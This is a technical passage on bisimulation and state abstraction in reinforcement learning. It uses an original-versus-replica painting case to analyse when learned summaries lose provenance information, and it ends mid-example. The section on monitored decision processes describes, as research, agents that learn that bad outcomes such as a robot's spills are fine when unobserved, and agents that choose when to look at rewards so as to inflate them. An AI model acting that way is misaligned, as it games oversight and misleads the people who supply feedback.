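Even with a perfect model, the reward condition keeps the original and the replica apart only if the reward depends on provenance. Suppose a designer calculates the reward from the camera image and gives 1 for each step that begins with a picture on the wall that looks like the painting. The reward is then 1 for "keep" and 0.8 for "exchange" after both h_N and h_S. Each action also has the same consequences after either history, so the coarsest bisimulation merges the two histories. The merger is exact, and comparing full reward distributions instead of averages would not prevent it.

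The agent always keeps the picture and earns 10 in every life, which is a perfect score by the designer's measure. A collector who wants the original would value the same behaviour at 5 on average, and different behaviour could have achieved 9.4.

A human judge can cause the same problem if they care about having the original but did not see whether the swap took place. Knowing only that the coin was fair, the judge gives a score of 0.5 at every step. The scores do not depend on provenance even though the judge's values do, so an agent rewarded with these scores has no reason to keep the two histories apart.

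To reward provenance, a designer has to define the reward on more than the present scene. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses a decision process in which the reward can depend on the entire sequence of states and actions. Most planning methods need a reward that depends only on the current state and action, so memory is added to the state. Each extended state corresponds to one of the original states, and transitions and rewards must match along corresponding paths. In the painting case, if the original state is just the visible scene, it has two extended states, one for each picture that could be on the wall. Bisimulation then keeps the two extended states separate. The designer still has to specify the reward as a function of the history, including the initial swap and the number of exchanges since.

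### Swaps missing from the record

If the swap happens while the camera is off, the agent has the same history whether or not it took place. An abstraction is a function of the history, so it can't distinguish the two cases. The best policy is to keep the picture, for an average of 5. An agent that saw the swap but merged the histories gets the same average, but here the agent lacks evidence, so a better abstraction wouldn't help.

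The reward condition gives partial protection when the agent has only partial evidence of a swap. Suppose the agent doesn't see the swap but may hear a noise, with probability 0.8 if there was a swap and 0.2 if there wasn't. After a noise, the original is on the wall with probability 0.2, so "keep" has an expected reward of 0.2. After silence, the expected reward is 0.8, so the reward condition separates the two histories. The agent should exchange after a noise, which is worth 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, and keep after silence, which is worth 8. The average is 7.6.

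Seeing the rewards is better than hearing the noise. An agent that missed the swap can keep the picture for one step and check the reward. A reward of 1 means that the original is on the wall, and the agent collects a total of 10. A reward of 0 means that the replica is on the wall, and the agent can exchange the pictures at the next step for a total of 0.9 × 8.8 = 7.92.

| Evidence available to the agent | Best average value |
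|---|---|
| It sees the swap | 9.4 |
| It misses the swap but sees its rewards | 8.96 |
| It misses the swap but may hear the noise | 7.6 |
| It has no evidence | 5 |

The visible reward works so well because it is a record of provenance. A person or another device must have kept track of the original to supply that reward.

The full history can also contain a swap that the agent's summary cannot retain. Hutter proposes a concrete search for a good φ that starts from a simple summary and repeatedly splits or merges states at random, usually accepting a change only if it lowers the cost. Each state in this search consists of the last few observations, and the number can vary from state to state. The swap recedes further into the past with every step, so any summary with a fixed maximum length eventually loses it. Including the bit that tracks the picture might lower Hutter's cost, but this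 search would never test it. This limitation comes from the set of summaries being searched, since the general theory allows φ to be any function of the history.

### Losses in the past

Bisimulation compares only future rewards. Suppose the swap causes a single loss of 5 when the agent sees it, and after that either picture earns 1 per step. "Keep" then earns 1 after both histories and "exchange" earns 0.8, so h_N and h_S are bisimilar. An agent that merges them always keeps the picture, which is the best policy in either case. If the swap took place, the agent has already lost 5, and no later action could recover that loss.

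The agent acts well, but its summary no longer records which picture it has, so it can't tell the owner whether the original is still on the wall. In the basic version of the case, a fire that destroyed both pictures would have a similar effect. All histories after the fire would have the same future rewards, so the criterion would merge those in which the original had been on the wall with those in which it had been in storage.

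Small changes to the reward can restore the distinction. If removing the original from the wall always reduced the reward by 5, the reward for "exchange" would be −4.2 with the original on the wall and 0.8 with the replica. The best policy would still be to keep whichever picture is there, but the reward condition would separate the histories because it compares the rewards for every action. A reward for answering the owner's question correctly would also separate them, however late the question came.

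### When predicting observations is enough

For many tasks, a summary that predicts observations keeps everything relevant to reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that two histories in the same causal state are also bisimilar if the reward is part of the observation. They show that such histories give the same probabilities for all future sequences of rewards and abstract states, then apply a 2009 theorem by Castro and colleagues.

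A more direct argument works whenever the reward is a function of the action and the resulting observation:

1. Histories in the same causal state give every next observation the same probability, for each action. The reward depends only on the action and the observation, so the expected rewards are equal.
2. After any action and observation that can occur, the two longer histories still agree on every test, as the division rule shows. They therefore belong to the same causal state as each other.
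3. The probability of moving to a given causal state is the total probability of the observations that lead there. These totals are equal for the two histories.

The first step gives the reward condition and the third gives the transition condition, so causal states form a bisimulation, though not necessarily the coarsest one. The cleaning robot's causal states, for example, must keep the wallpaper colour. Zhang and colleagues' introduction nevertheless describes causal states as the coarsest bisimulation.

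One of their experiments shows the theorem's favourable case. An agent in a grid world must pick up a key and then go through a door. It loses 0.1 per step and gains 0.5 for picking up the key and 1 for passing through the door. Once the agent has the key, nothing in view shows that it does. In the first of two layouts, an agent that used only the current observation scored an average of −9.46 over ten runs, while one that used learned causal states scored 0.5, the best possible result. The agent needs the key to get through the door and see what is behind it, so a summary that predicts observations has to record whether the agent has the key.

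In the basic version of the painting case, the reward is not a function of the action and observation, so the theorem doesn't apply. It does apply once the reward is added to the observation. The test "keep, then receive a reward of 1" then has probability 1 after h_N and 0 after h_S, so the two histories belong to different causal states.

So the danger is limited to values that the prediction target leaves out. Zhang and colleagues train their summary to predict rewards as well as observations. Predicting observations alone would preserve the important distinction in the key task, but only predicting rewards would preserve the distinction between the original painting and the replica.

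### Rewards that the agent doesn't see

A reward can exist without being visible to the agent. The reward function assigns a reward to each history and action, and the reward signal is what reaches the agent. The reward condition in bisimulation concerns the function. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) separates the two formally. In its framework, the environment produces a reward at every step, and a second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. The agent may be able to influence the monitor, for example by asking for feedback. The agent's goal is to maximise total reward, including rewards it doesn't see.

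Their example is a household robot that receives feedback from its owner. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it gets no negative feedback, but the spill is still bad. A robot that learned only from this feedback might conclude that spilling water is fine as long as nobody is watching.

An agent that treats a missing reward as zero can prefer a worse policy. In a small example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and chooses at each move whether to see its reward. Going from A to B and back brings rewards of 2 and −10, while going from B to C and back brings 1 and −1. The best long-run policy is to move between B and C, for a total of 0 per round trip. But if the agent counts unseen rewards as zero, it can look only when it is about to earn the 2, so that moving between A and B appears to bring 2 per round trip instead of −8.

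Parisi and colleagues tested five learning methods on three versions of a small grid world. In two versions, some squares carried a penalty of 10. The method that counted unseen rewards as zero learned to walk over the penalty squares without asking for feedback. Only one method found the best policy in all three versions. It kept a running average of the rewards it had seen for each state and action, and used this average whenever the reward was hidden.

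Parisi and colleagues prove that this method works under three conditions: the agent can keep returning to every state, it can see the reward for each state and action in at least some circumstances, and the monitor never shows a false reward. If the monitor never shows any reward, no agent can learn the best policy from experience.

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example in which the best policy never observes the reward. A corridor has a small reward at one end and a large one at the other, and the agent can see what it earns only by pressing a button, which carries a penalty. Once it knows where the large reward is, it should go there without pressing the button, because it receives the reward either way.

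In the basic painting case, the original earns 1 per step while the agent is at work, even though no signal arrives. A designer who knows the reward function, or who has recorded rewards during training, can use that information to check whether h_N and h_S may be merged. An agent that has never seen a reward can't make this check, and if it counts missing rewards as zero, all its histories appear to have the same reward and the criterion lets it merge them all.

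The running average wouldn't solve this by itself. In the experiments, the agent could see the state of the environment, so it could keep a separate average for each state. If the painting agent keeps one average for each view of the wall, the rewards of 1 and 0 go into the same average, so it needs a summary that already separates the pictures.

### When the agent can't change which picture it has

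Now suppose the agent can't exchange the pictures, so "keep" is its only action. The original is worth 10 and the replica is worth 0. Whether the two histories merge depends on the criterion.

| Criterion | With "exchange" available | Without "exchange" |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | separate | separate |
| Q\*-irrelevance | separate | separate |
| a\*-irrelevance | separate | separate |
| π\*-irrelevance | separate | merged |
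| Observation-predictive state | merged | merged |

When exchange is possible, the best action is to keep the original and exchange the replica, so π\*-irrelevance keeps the histories separate. Without exchange, the best action is the same for both, so π\*-irrelevance merges them. Among the other criteria that Walsh and colleagues list, a\*-irrelevance still separates the histories because their values differ (10 and 0), and model-irrelevance does so because their immediate rewards differ (1 and 0).

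As long as exchange remains impossible, merging does not lower the agent's average earnings, which are 5 whether or not it remembers the swap. The extra bit that model-irrelevance keeps changes what the agent expects to earn but none of its choices.

The bit becomes useful if the owner unexpectedly allows exchanges again. An agent that has kept the bit can recover the original if necessary and expect 9.4 from then on, while an agent that has kept only its merged summary can expect 5. The bit can also be useful when the agent knows about the change in advance. If exchange first becomes possible at the tenth step, the best action for the first nine steps is to keep either picture, so π\*-irrelevance merges the histories for those steps and requires them to be separate at the tenth. By then, an agent that stores only its summary no longer has the information to separate them.

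This matters for agents that learn by trial and error without a world model. Ni and colleagues note that training a summary only with a policy can give π\*-irrelevance. Training it with action values can give Q\*-irrelevance. An agent trained the first way, in a world where it can never exchange the pictures, doesn't need to remember which one it has, even if its reward depends on the difference at every step.

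## How much of the protection survives when merging is approximate or learned?

Exact bisimulation separates two histories if they differ at all in reward or transition probabilities. An agent that estimates these quantities from data will almost never find two histories that agree exactly, so in practice it has to merge histories that are close. It may then merge the original and the replica even though the criterion includes reward.

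### A distance between histories

Requiring exact agreement can keep states separate because of very small differences. Suppose that when the cleaning robot waits, a clean floor stays clean with probability 0.8 in the red room and 0.79 in the blue room. Partition refinement then separates all four states, just as it does when the blue room's probability is 0.5. But a difference of 0.01 could easily be an estimation error, and the best policy is the same in both rooms.

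Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. This bisimulation metric is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and it grows smoothly with differences in rewards and transition probabilities. It satisfies

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ c_R |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T W_d(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

Here c_R and c_T are weights on rewards and transitions, and P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states. W_d is the Wasserstein distance, which Ferns and colleagues explain as a shipping problem. Each possible next state of s is a depot with a supply of goods proportional to its probability, and each possible next state of t is a customer with a demand proportional to its probability. Shipping one unit from x to y costs d(x, y), and W_d is the lowest total cost of meeting the demand.

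For the robot waiting in a clean room, the optimal transport plan moves 0.79 of the probability from "clean, red" to "clean, blue" and 0.2 from "dirty, red" to "dirty, blue". The remaining 0.01 must move from "clean, red" to "dirty, blue". Those two states are far apart because their rewards differ, but the amount moved between them is very small.

The distance d appears on both sides of the formula, so the definition is circular, like that of bisimulation. If every distance starts at zero and the formula is applied repeatedly, each time to the previous results, the distances converge to a fixed point, a set of distances that the formula leaves unchanged. The 2004 version requires the two weights to add up to at most 1. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2006) gives rewards a weight of 1 and transitions any weight between 0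 and 1. With weights of 1 and 0.9, the robot's two clean states are about 0.26 apart, while a clean and a dirty floor in the red room are 3.57 apart.

In the painting case, the rewards after h_N and h_S differ by 1 for both actions. Whichever action the agent takes, one history leads to the original on the wall and the other to the replica, so the next states are again d apart. Therefore d = 1 + 0.9d, which gives d = 10. Applying the formula repeatedly from d = 0 gives 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10. Without the reward term, the equation is d = 0.9d, so the distance is 0.

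The metric limits how far apart two values can be. If c_T is at least as large as the discount factor γ, then

c_R |V\*(s) − V\*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

To see why, fix an action and pair the next states according to the shipping plan. If the values in each pair differ by no more than the distance between the two states, the average values differ by no more than the shipping cost. Adding the difference in immediate reward gives the right side of the formula for d.

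In the painting case, the optimal values are 10 and 8.8, a difference of only 1.2. The distance is much larger because it reflects what happens when the agent acts the same way after both histories. If the agent always keeps the picture, it earns 10 after h_N and 0 after h_S. This difference of 10 is more informative than the difference of 1.2 because merging forces the agent to treat the histories alike.

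### Thresholds and scales

Suppose the original is worth w per step instead of 1, and the penalty for an exchange is still 0.2. The distance between h_N and h_S is then 10w. The table shows what happens if a designer merges all histories less than 0.5 apart.

| Worth of the original per step | Distance | Merged? | Loss on the replica history if merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | no | 8.8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | no | 0.7 |
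| 0.04 | 0.4 | yes | 0.16 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | yes | 0 |

At w = 0.04, recovering the original incurs a penalty of 0.2 now and yields 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 later. An agent that has merged the histories never recovers it and misses the net gain of 0.16. At w = 0.02, recovering the original isn't worth the penalty, so the agent loses no reward by forgetting which picture is on the wall.

The threshold erases only small values, but an error of 0.01 in one probability was enough to put the robot's two clean rooms 0.26 apart. A designer who sets the threshold high enough to ignore errors of that size will also erase an original worth 0.02 per step, and a slightly higher threshold will erase one worth 0.04.

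Rescaling rewards can also make large differences in value small enough to merge. Ferns and colleagues (2004) assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and note that dividing by the range of rewards achieves this. Suppose the agent also does another job and its rewards range over 25 units. After rescaling, an original worth 1 per step is worth 0.04, and the penalty of 0.2 becomes 0.008. With the same weights, the distance between the two histories is 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 merges them. The loss on the replica history is 0.352 on the new scale, which is the full 8.8 on the old one.

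The weights matter in the same way. For a discount factor of 0.9, the 2004 paper suggests a weight of 0.1 on rewards and 0.9 on transitions. With these weights, the distance is w instead of 10w, so the same threshold of 0.5 merges the histories for any w below 0.5. When w is just below 0.5, the loss on the replica history is almost 4.3.

The distance between two histories also shrinks the longer their difference in reward is delayed. Suppose the picture doesn't affect reward until T steps from now, when the owner asks whether it is the original and a correct answer earns 1. The two histories are now 0.9ᵀ apart. With seven steps to go, that is 0.48, so the agent merges them. The distance would rise to 1 by the time the owner asks, but by then the agent's summary no longer records the swap.

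Some ways of applying a threshold can merge histories that are far apart. One method in Ferns and colleagues' 2006 paper adds a state to a group if it is within the threshold of any state already there. Suppose the agent hears noises of varying loudness, and each loudness implies a different probability that the original is on the wall. With w = 1, two histories with probabilities p and q are 10|p − q| apart. If the possible probabilities are 0, 0.04, 0.08 and so on up to 1, neighbouring histories are 0.4 apart. A threshold of 0.5 then puts all of them in one group, including the histories with probabilities 0 and 1, which are 10 apart.

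The usual guarantee avoids this problem by limiting the distance between every pair in a group. Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, state it as follows. If all merged states are within 2ε of each other, and c_T is at least γ, then the optimal values in the merged model differ from the true ones by at most

2ε / (c_R(1 − γ))

For the painting case with w = 0.04, 2ε is 0.4 and the limit is 0.4/0.1 = 4. If the merged model averages the rewards, it predicts a value of 0.2. The true values are 0.4 and 0.16, so the actual errors are 0.2 and 0.04. A limit of 4 is useless because no policy can earn more than 0.4.

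The guarantee also covers only the predicted values, not what the agent loses by acting on them. If every estimated action value is wrong by at most δ, the action that looks best can be up to 2δ worse than the true best action. The agent can repeat this mistake at every step, for a total loss of up to 2δ/(1 − γ).

### Putting a price on memory

A threshold either keeps a distinction or drops it. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, lets a summary become vague by degrees. Rate-distortion theory studies how much accuracy a message loses when it has to be short. If the method compresses only states and leaves actions alone, it looks for the summary that minimises

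I(summary; state) + β × average distortion

I is mutual information, the number of bits the summary carries about the state. Distortion is the bisimulation distance between the true state and the state the summary substitutes for it. Increasing β favours accurate summaries over short ones.

In the painting case, recording the wrong picture gives a distortion of 10w. With a fair coin, the best summary records the wrong picture with probability 1/(1 + 2^(10wβ)). For β = 0.5, that probability is 3% when w = 1 and 47% when w = 0.04, which is barely better than guessing.

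The method protects rare events less well because it averages distortion over the data. If a swap happens in only 1% of lives, storing anything about it is worthwhile only if 10wβ is greater than log₂(0.99/0.01), or about 6.6. With w = 1 and β = 0.5, 10wβ is only 5. The best summary then represents the original as always on the wall and misses every swap, with a loss of 8.8 each time. Rosas gives conditions under which the average distortion still limits the worst case, but a designer would have to check that they hold.

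Rosas also proves that the total error in estimated value is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

Learning error measures how far the agent is from solving its simplified problem, and abstraction error is the harm done by the simplification. This suggests starting with a coarse summary and refining it once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error, because more practice on the simplified problem would then bring little benefit.

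In practice the method uses average distortion to decide when to refine. A painting agent that starts with everything merged has an average distortion of 5 if half of all lives contain a swap, but only 0.1 if 1% do. It would therefore refine its summary much later when swaps are rare.

Rosas tested the method on three small problems: moving between four rooms, driving a taxi, and fetching a key to open a door. The method reached optimal performance with about 32%, 16% and 13% of the original state-action pairs, respectively. Exact bisimulation couldn't shrink any of the three problems. The savings come from allowing errors in value that don't change the best policy. An agent that can't currently exchange the pictures could drop its provenance bit in the same way.

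### Learning the distance from experience

Computing the metric exactly is slow. In Ferns and colleagues' 2006 experiments, a grid world with 36 states took 41 seconds at a discount factor of 0.9, and the exact method did not finish on a grid with 100 states. Estimating each transition from ten samples worked on the larger grids and gave groupings almost as good. Camera images need a different approach because there are far too many to compare in pairs.

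Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a neural network to place states in a space where distance approximates the metric. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, describe a general version of its training rule. The algorithm draws pairs of states from past experience and computes a summary φ of each. A learned model predicts the distribution of the next summary. The algorithm then adjusts φ to reduce

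½ ( ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ − |r_s − r_t| − γW )²

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two predicted distributions. The network thus learns to make the distance between two summaries equal to the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between what comes next.

DBC's metric is on-policy, meaning it averages rewards and transitions over the actions the agent currently takes, whereas the original metric uses the action that makes the two states differ most. Averaging is much easier when there are many possible actions, but it can hide a rule that the agent has always followed. In the variant where either picture earns 1 per step but removing the original picture loses 5, the original metric puts the two histories 50 apart because their rewards for "exchange" differ by 5. For an agent that always keeps the picture, the on-policy distance is 0. Because that agent has never moved the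 original picture, its summary can lose track of which picture it must not move.

Sparse rewards cause a more general problem. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that if transitions are deterministic, the average on-policy distance between two states is

c_R / (1 − c_T) × the average difference in reward

With weights of 1 and 0.9, the average distance is ten times the average difference in reward. If an agent earns 1 on one step in a thousand, two randomly chosen states differ in reward about 0.2% of the time, and their average distance is 0.02. If the agent hasn't earned any reward, every distance is 0 and the network can satisfy the training rule by giving every state the same summary. Researchers call this representation collapse. The collapse can persist because an agent that summarizes every state the same way is unlikely to find the reward that would distinguish them.

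The same formula applies to provenance. Across many lives in which the agent always keeps the picture, the average distance is 5 if half the lives contain a swap and 0.2 if 1% do. The value of the original matters even more because the training rule squares the error. If the network gives both histories the same summary, each pair adds a penalty of ½w², which is 0.5 for w = 1 and 0.0008 for w = 0.04. An original worth 1/25 as much therefore produces 1/625 of the penalty, and training must also reduce errors elsewhere in the network.

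Summaries can also spread apart without limit if the model keeps predicting next summaries that are further apart than the current ones. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong address this by confining all summaries to a ball whose size they calculate from the range of rewards. To counter collapse, they add an intrinsic reward for reaching states where the agent's predictions are poor, and they train the summaries so that a second network can infer from two successive summaries which action the agent took.

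They tested these changes on a pole-balancing task, after narrowing the range of angles that earned a reward to 1% of its usual size. DBC struggled, although an ordinary learning method without bisimulation solved the task. When they added random numbers to the observations, the ordinary method failed too, but DBC with the size limit and intrinsic rewards succeeded. On a sparse-reward task with camera images and distracting videos, DBC made no progress, while the modified method learned.

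Neither signal would reliably preserve the original in the painting case. Every observation after the first is perfectly predictable, so the intrinsic reward soon disappears. To infer whether the agent exchanged the pictures, the second network needs only a bit that flips at each exchange. That bit can start at 0 in every life, so it doesn't have to record whether the initial swap happened. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding information that seems unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations.

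### Predicting rewards and the next summary

A network can also aim for bisimulation without learning distances. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, by Benjamin Freed and colleagues, does this with a method called VIBES. It trains an encoder, which turns a history into a summary z, together with networks that predict the reward and the next summary. A further network, the adversary, also predicts the next summary, but it receives the full history. VIBES maximises the average over its data of

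Σₜ [ log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(zₜ | full history) + log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ) ]

where p stands for predictions from the summary and q for the adversary's prediction. If the encoder has dropped something that helps predict the next summary, the adversary can still find it in the history and predict better. Training then adjusts the encoder to close the gap. The last term does the same for rewards.

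Freed and colleagues define the sufficiency violation as the information that the summary is missing:

Δ = Σₜ [ I(zₜ; history | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) + I(rₜ; history | zₜ, aₜ) ]

The first part is what the history would add to a prediction of the next summary, and the second is what it would add to a prediction of the reward. If the prediction networks are flexible enough, maximising the objective is the same as minimising Δ.

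In the painting case with a fair coin, a constant summary has no violation in the first part. But under that summary the reward for "keep" is equally likely to be 1 or 0, while the history determines it, so the second part is one bit at every step on which the agent keeps the picture. Storing which picture is on the wall removes the violation.

When rewards are exact, their size doesn't affect this count. Telling 0.04 from 0 takes one bit, just like telling 1 from 0. If the rewards contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 1 still provides almost a full bit per step, but a difference of 0.04 provides only about 0.03 bits. The noise then acts much like a merging threshold. The count also falls when swaps are rare. If only 1% of lives contain a swap, the violation is about 0.08 bits per step, even when the rewards are exact and the original is worth 1.

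Freed and colleagues prove that the best possible encoder groups histories into a bisimulation under three demanding assumptions. The first is that some encoder and model in the chosen class can make both kinds of prediction exactly, the second is that the adversary is optimal, and the third is that the training data cover all histories and actions. The third would fail for an agent that had never moved the original and so had no record of the penalty for moving it. The first fails for VIBES itself because its encoder adds a little noise to each summary, and in practice the method can only make Δ small.

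A small Δ doesn't guarantee a small loss, and Freed and colleagues don't derive a bound on lost value from it. The painting case shows why this would be difficult. With exact rewards and a fair coin, merging the histories produces a violation of one bit per step whether w is 1 or 0.04, but it lowers the agent's average total by 4.4 when w = 1 and by 0.08 when w = 0.04.

The experiments concern a different problem. In the Distracting Control Suite, an agent controls simulated robots from camera images while videos play in the background, colours change and the camera moves. Freed and colleagues compared methods on six tasks after 500,000 steps of training, using background videos that the agents hadn't seen before. The table shows some of the average scores.

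| Method | What shapes the summary | Average over six tasks | Reaching task |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | rewards and next summary, with adversary | 701 | 930 |
| VIBES without adversary | rewards and next summary | 606 | 925 |
| HRSSM | another bisimulation-based method | 599 | 598 |
| VIBES network with a different objective | reconstructing images and predicting rewards | 417 | 360 |
| DreamerV3 | reconstructing images and predicting rewards | 277 | 332 |
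| DBC | learned bisimulation distance | 68 | 89 |

DBC had the lowest average of all the methods in the comparison, including several not in the table. But HRSSM, which also builds on bisimulation, did far better, so DBC's result reflects how it learns the metric more than it reflects bisimulation itself.

The reaching task comes closest to testing retention. A robot arm has to touch a target whose position changes from one attempt to the next. The arm can't move the target, so a summary focused on what the agent controls may leave it out. Freed and colleagues suggest that VIBES does well because predicting rewards requires the target's position. This is encouraging for provenance, which may also affect only reward. However, the target is visible in the images, so the agent doesn't have to remember it.

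The other benchmark, Realistic ManiSkill, places a robot arm in front of images of real rooms. VIBES scored 562 to DreamerV3's 607 for lifting a cube, and 757 to 851 for turning a tap. Neither difference was statistically significant, and VIBES used less than a third as many learned parameters. For each camera image, Freed and colleagues also found the five images from other attempts with the most similar summaries. In the cube task, 8% of these neighbours had the same background as the original image under VIBES, and 41% did under DreamerV3. If the summaries contained no information about the background, about 1% would match, because there were 88 rooms.

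These results show that VIBES removes much of the irrelevant information. To test whether it keeps the relevant information, an experimenter could run the same neighbour test on the painting case and count how often neighbouring summaries agree on which picture is on the wall. Summaries that had lost this information would agree 50% of the time.

### Bisimulation without the reward

Some methods described as bisimulation keep the transition condition but drop the reward condition. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) adds a bisimulation encoder to a world model that uses image features from a pretrained network. Its training rule makes the distance between two summaries match the discounted distance between the predicted next summaries. The rule has no reward term because the model is meant to learn from recordings without rewards and then work for many goals.

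Under this criterion, the distance between h_N and h_S is 0. Giving every image the same summary would satisfy the rule, so Toso and colleagues add a term that forces the summaries to vary. This term prevents complete collapse, but it doesn't specify which differences the summaries must reflect. It couldn't help in the painting case, because the encoder computes each summary from a single image, and the original and the replica produce the same image. The model that predicts the next summary receives several past summaries, but only up to a fixed number, so it eventually loses information about the swap.

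Toso and colleagues suggest that the reward isn't needed, partly because of a result on a navigation task. When they included a reward predictor, its error quickly fell almost to zero, so it then gave the encoder little training signal. But the task is to move a ball to a target in a maze, and the image shows the ball's position, so this test couldn't reveal a problem with rewards that depend on something no longer in view.

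They also prove a limit on how much the cost of a plan can differ between two situations that are close under the reward-free metric. The cost in the proof is the squared distance between the current summary and the summary of a goal image, so it can't include anything the summary leaves out. If an owner gave the agent a photograph of the original on the wall as its goal, a photograph of the replica would do just as well.

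As intended, JEPA-Bisim was less affected by visual distractions than the standard world model. In the maze, changing the background or adding moving dots reduced the standard model's success rate by 21.5% on average, while JEPA-Bisim's rose slightly. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, with only 1,000 training samples, the average reductions were 47.6% for the standard model and 7.8% for JEPA-Bisim. On the original background, JEPA-Bisim was less successful than the standard model, at 36% against 48%. As with VIBES, the tests vary things that an agent should ignore, so an encoder that discarded all information about the past beyond the last few images could still do well on them.

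### Tests of memory

The passive T-maze is closer to the painting case. An agent sees a signal at the start, walks down a corridor, and has to turn left or right at the end according to the signal. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) uses a version in which the correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn earns 0. The observations also include random numbers, so the task tests whether the agent can remember the signal while ignoring a distraction.

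The signal doesn't affect what the agent will see until it receives its reward. A summary that predicts only observations, or only its own next value, can therefore drop the signal. An agent using either summary would then be right half the time. A summary that also predicts reward has to keep the signal until the turn, at least if learning is perfect.

The length of the corridor affects the methods differently. Under the bisimulation metric, two histories with different signals are γᴸ apart when the turn is L steps away. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) calculates that the best policy in a related memory task, on a 17-by-17 grid, needs to remember at most 51 steps. A reward difference of 1 after 51 steps gives a distance of 0.005 with a discount factor of 0.9, and 0.6 with a discount factor of 0.99. A merging threshold of 0.5 would therefore erase the signal at 0.9 but keep it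 at 0.99.

The sufficiency violation in VIBES totals at least one bit, however long the corridor delays the turn. That bit is missing from the prediction of the reward if the summary has lost the signal by the time of the turn, or from the prediction of the next summary if the signal is dropped halfway down the corridor and later recovered from the full history. A real network may still fail to learn the connection over a long delay, so success rates at different delays would be very informative.

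Ni and colleagues made the closest comparison of the different kinds of agent, but on other tasks. They trained agents with limited vision on 20 small grid worlds, rewarding them only for completing the task. All the agents learned action values. Those that also learned to predict observations did best on average, followed by those that also learned to predict their next summary, and then those that learned only action values. This ranking needn't hold in a T-maze, where predicting observations gives an agent no reason to keep the signal.

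Ni and colleagues also measured collapse by counting how many independent directions the summaries used, out of a possible 128. The number fell during training for agents that learned only action values, as expected when rewards are sparse. It also fell for some agents that predicted their next summary, because an encoder can make its summaries easier to predict by making them all alike. Comparing each prediction with the output of a slowly changing copy of the encoder prevented the fall. But a summary that uses many directions may still lack the one that distinguishes an original from a replica.

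Keeping the information isn't always enough either. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) studies agents that store facts about a maze in a separate memory, and measures how well each agent's world model predicts the reward for reaching a goal. When the reward predictor had no direct access to the memory, the score was 0.482 for goals in view and 0.154 for goals the agent had to remember. With direct access, the scores rose to 0.679 and 0.587. A painting agent could likewise have the swap in its memory and still predict the same reward for both pictures if that fact never reached its reward predictor.

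## What goes wrong when reward is learned after the world model has been compressed?

VIBES and Deep Bisimulation for Control use rewards while they learn the summary. Many designers instead build a world model first (a learned model that predicts what follows from the agent's actions) and bring in rewards once it is finished. This order makes sense because video without rewards is plentiful, while someone has to supply every reward, and because one world model can serve many tasks. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, treats knowledge of the world as something an agent should reuse across tasks, and assumes that each task comes with a reward function.

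The order has three steps:

1. Train an encoder φ to compress each history h into a latent state z that is good for prediction.
2. Freeze φ, so that later training can't change it.
3. Collect reward labels and fit a reward model that takes z and an action a.

Step 1 includes no condition on reward. In the painting case, an encoder that keeps only what helps predict observations maps h_N and h_S to the same z, so the reward model in step 3 receives the same input after both histories.

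Testing the encoder before step 2 might not reveal this loss. Huang (2026), in *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model*, proposes testing a compressed state by checking whether older history improves the predictions made from it. In the painting case it doesn't, because z already predicts every view of the wall with certainty. The test would reveal the loss only if the designer also tried to predict rewards, which don't exist yet.

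### The fitted reward is an average

Suppose the reward model outputs the number c for a given z and a. Its average squared error is

E[(R − c)² | z, a] = Var(R | z, a) + (E[R | z, a] − c)²

The second term is zero when c equals the average reward E[R | z, a], so this average is the best possible fit. The first term is the variance of the reward among the merged histories. It doesn't contain c, so no choice of c can reduce it.

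With a fair coin, "keep" earns 1 in half of the merged histories and 0 in the other half. The fitted reward is 0.5 and the remaining error is 0.25. More labels only bring the estimate closer to 0.5. If the model averages n labels, its expected error on a new example is 0.25 × (1 + 1/n), which is 0.275 for 10 labels and 0.25025 for 1,000. A larger network doesn't help either, because the merged histories share the same z, and any function of z gives them the same predicted reward.

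A reward model that predicts a probability for each possible reward would give 1 and 0 a probability of 0.5 each. But that would also be the right prediction for a reward that depended on a fresh coin toss at every step, so it doesn't show that anything is missing from z.

The error can also be small. If the original is on the wall in 95% of the training histories, the fitted reward for "keep" is 0.95 and the mean squared error is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Most of this comes from the replicas, which are worth nothing but are also scored 0.95. The squared error is about 0.9 for a replica and 0.0025 for an original. A model fitted to absolute error would predict the median, which is 1, so the replicas would not lower the predicted reward at all.

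### How planning makes it worse

If the agent leaves the pictures alone, a fitted reward of 0.95 is at least right on average. Planning can change that, because the average depends on which histories are in the training data:

E[R | z, a] = Σ P(h | z, a) R(h, a)

The sum runs over the histories merged into z, and P(h | z, a) is the share of each in the data. The fitted model treats these shares as fixed, but an agent's actions can change them.

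Suppose a dealer visits once in every life and offers to take the original permanently, wherever it is, and leave a replica in its place. Accepting saves 0.3, for example in insurance. The wall looks the same afterwards, so z is the same whether or not the agent accepted.

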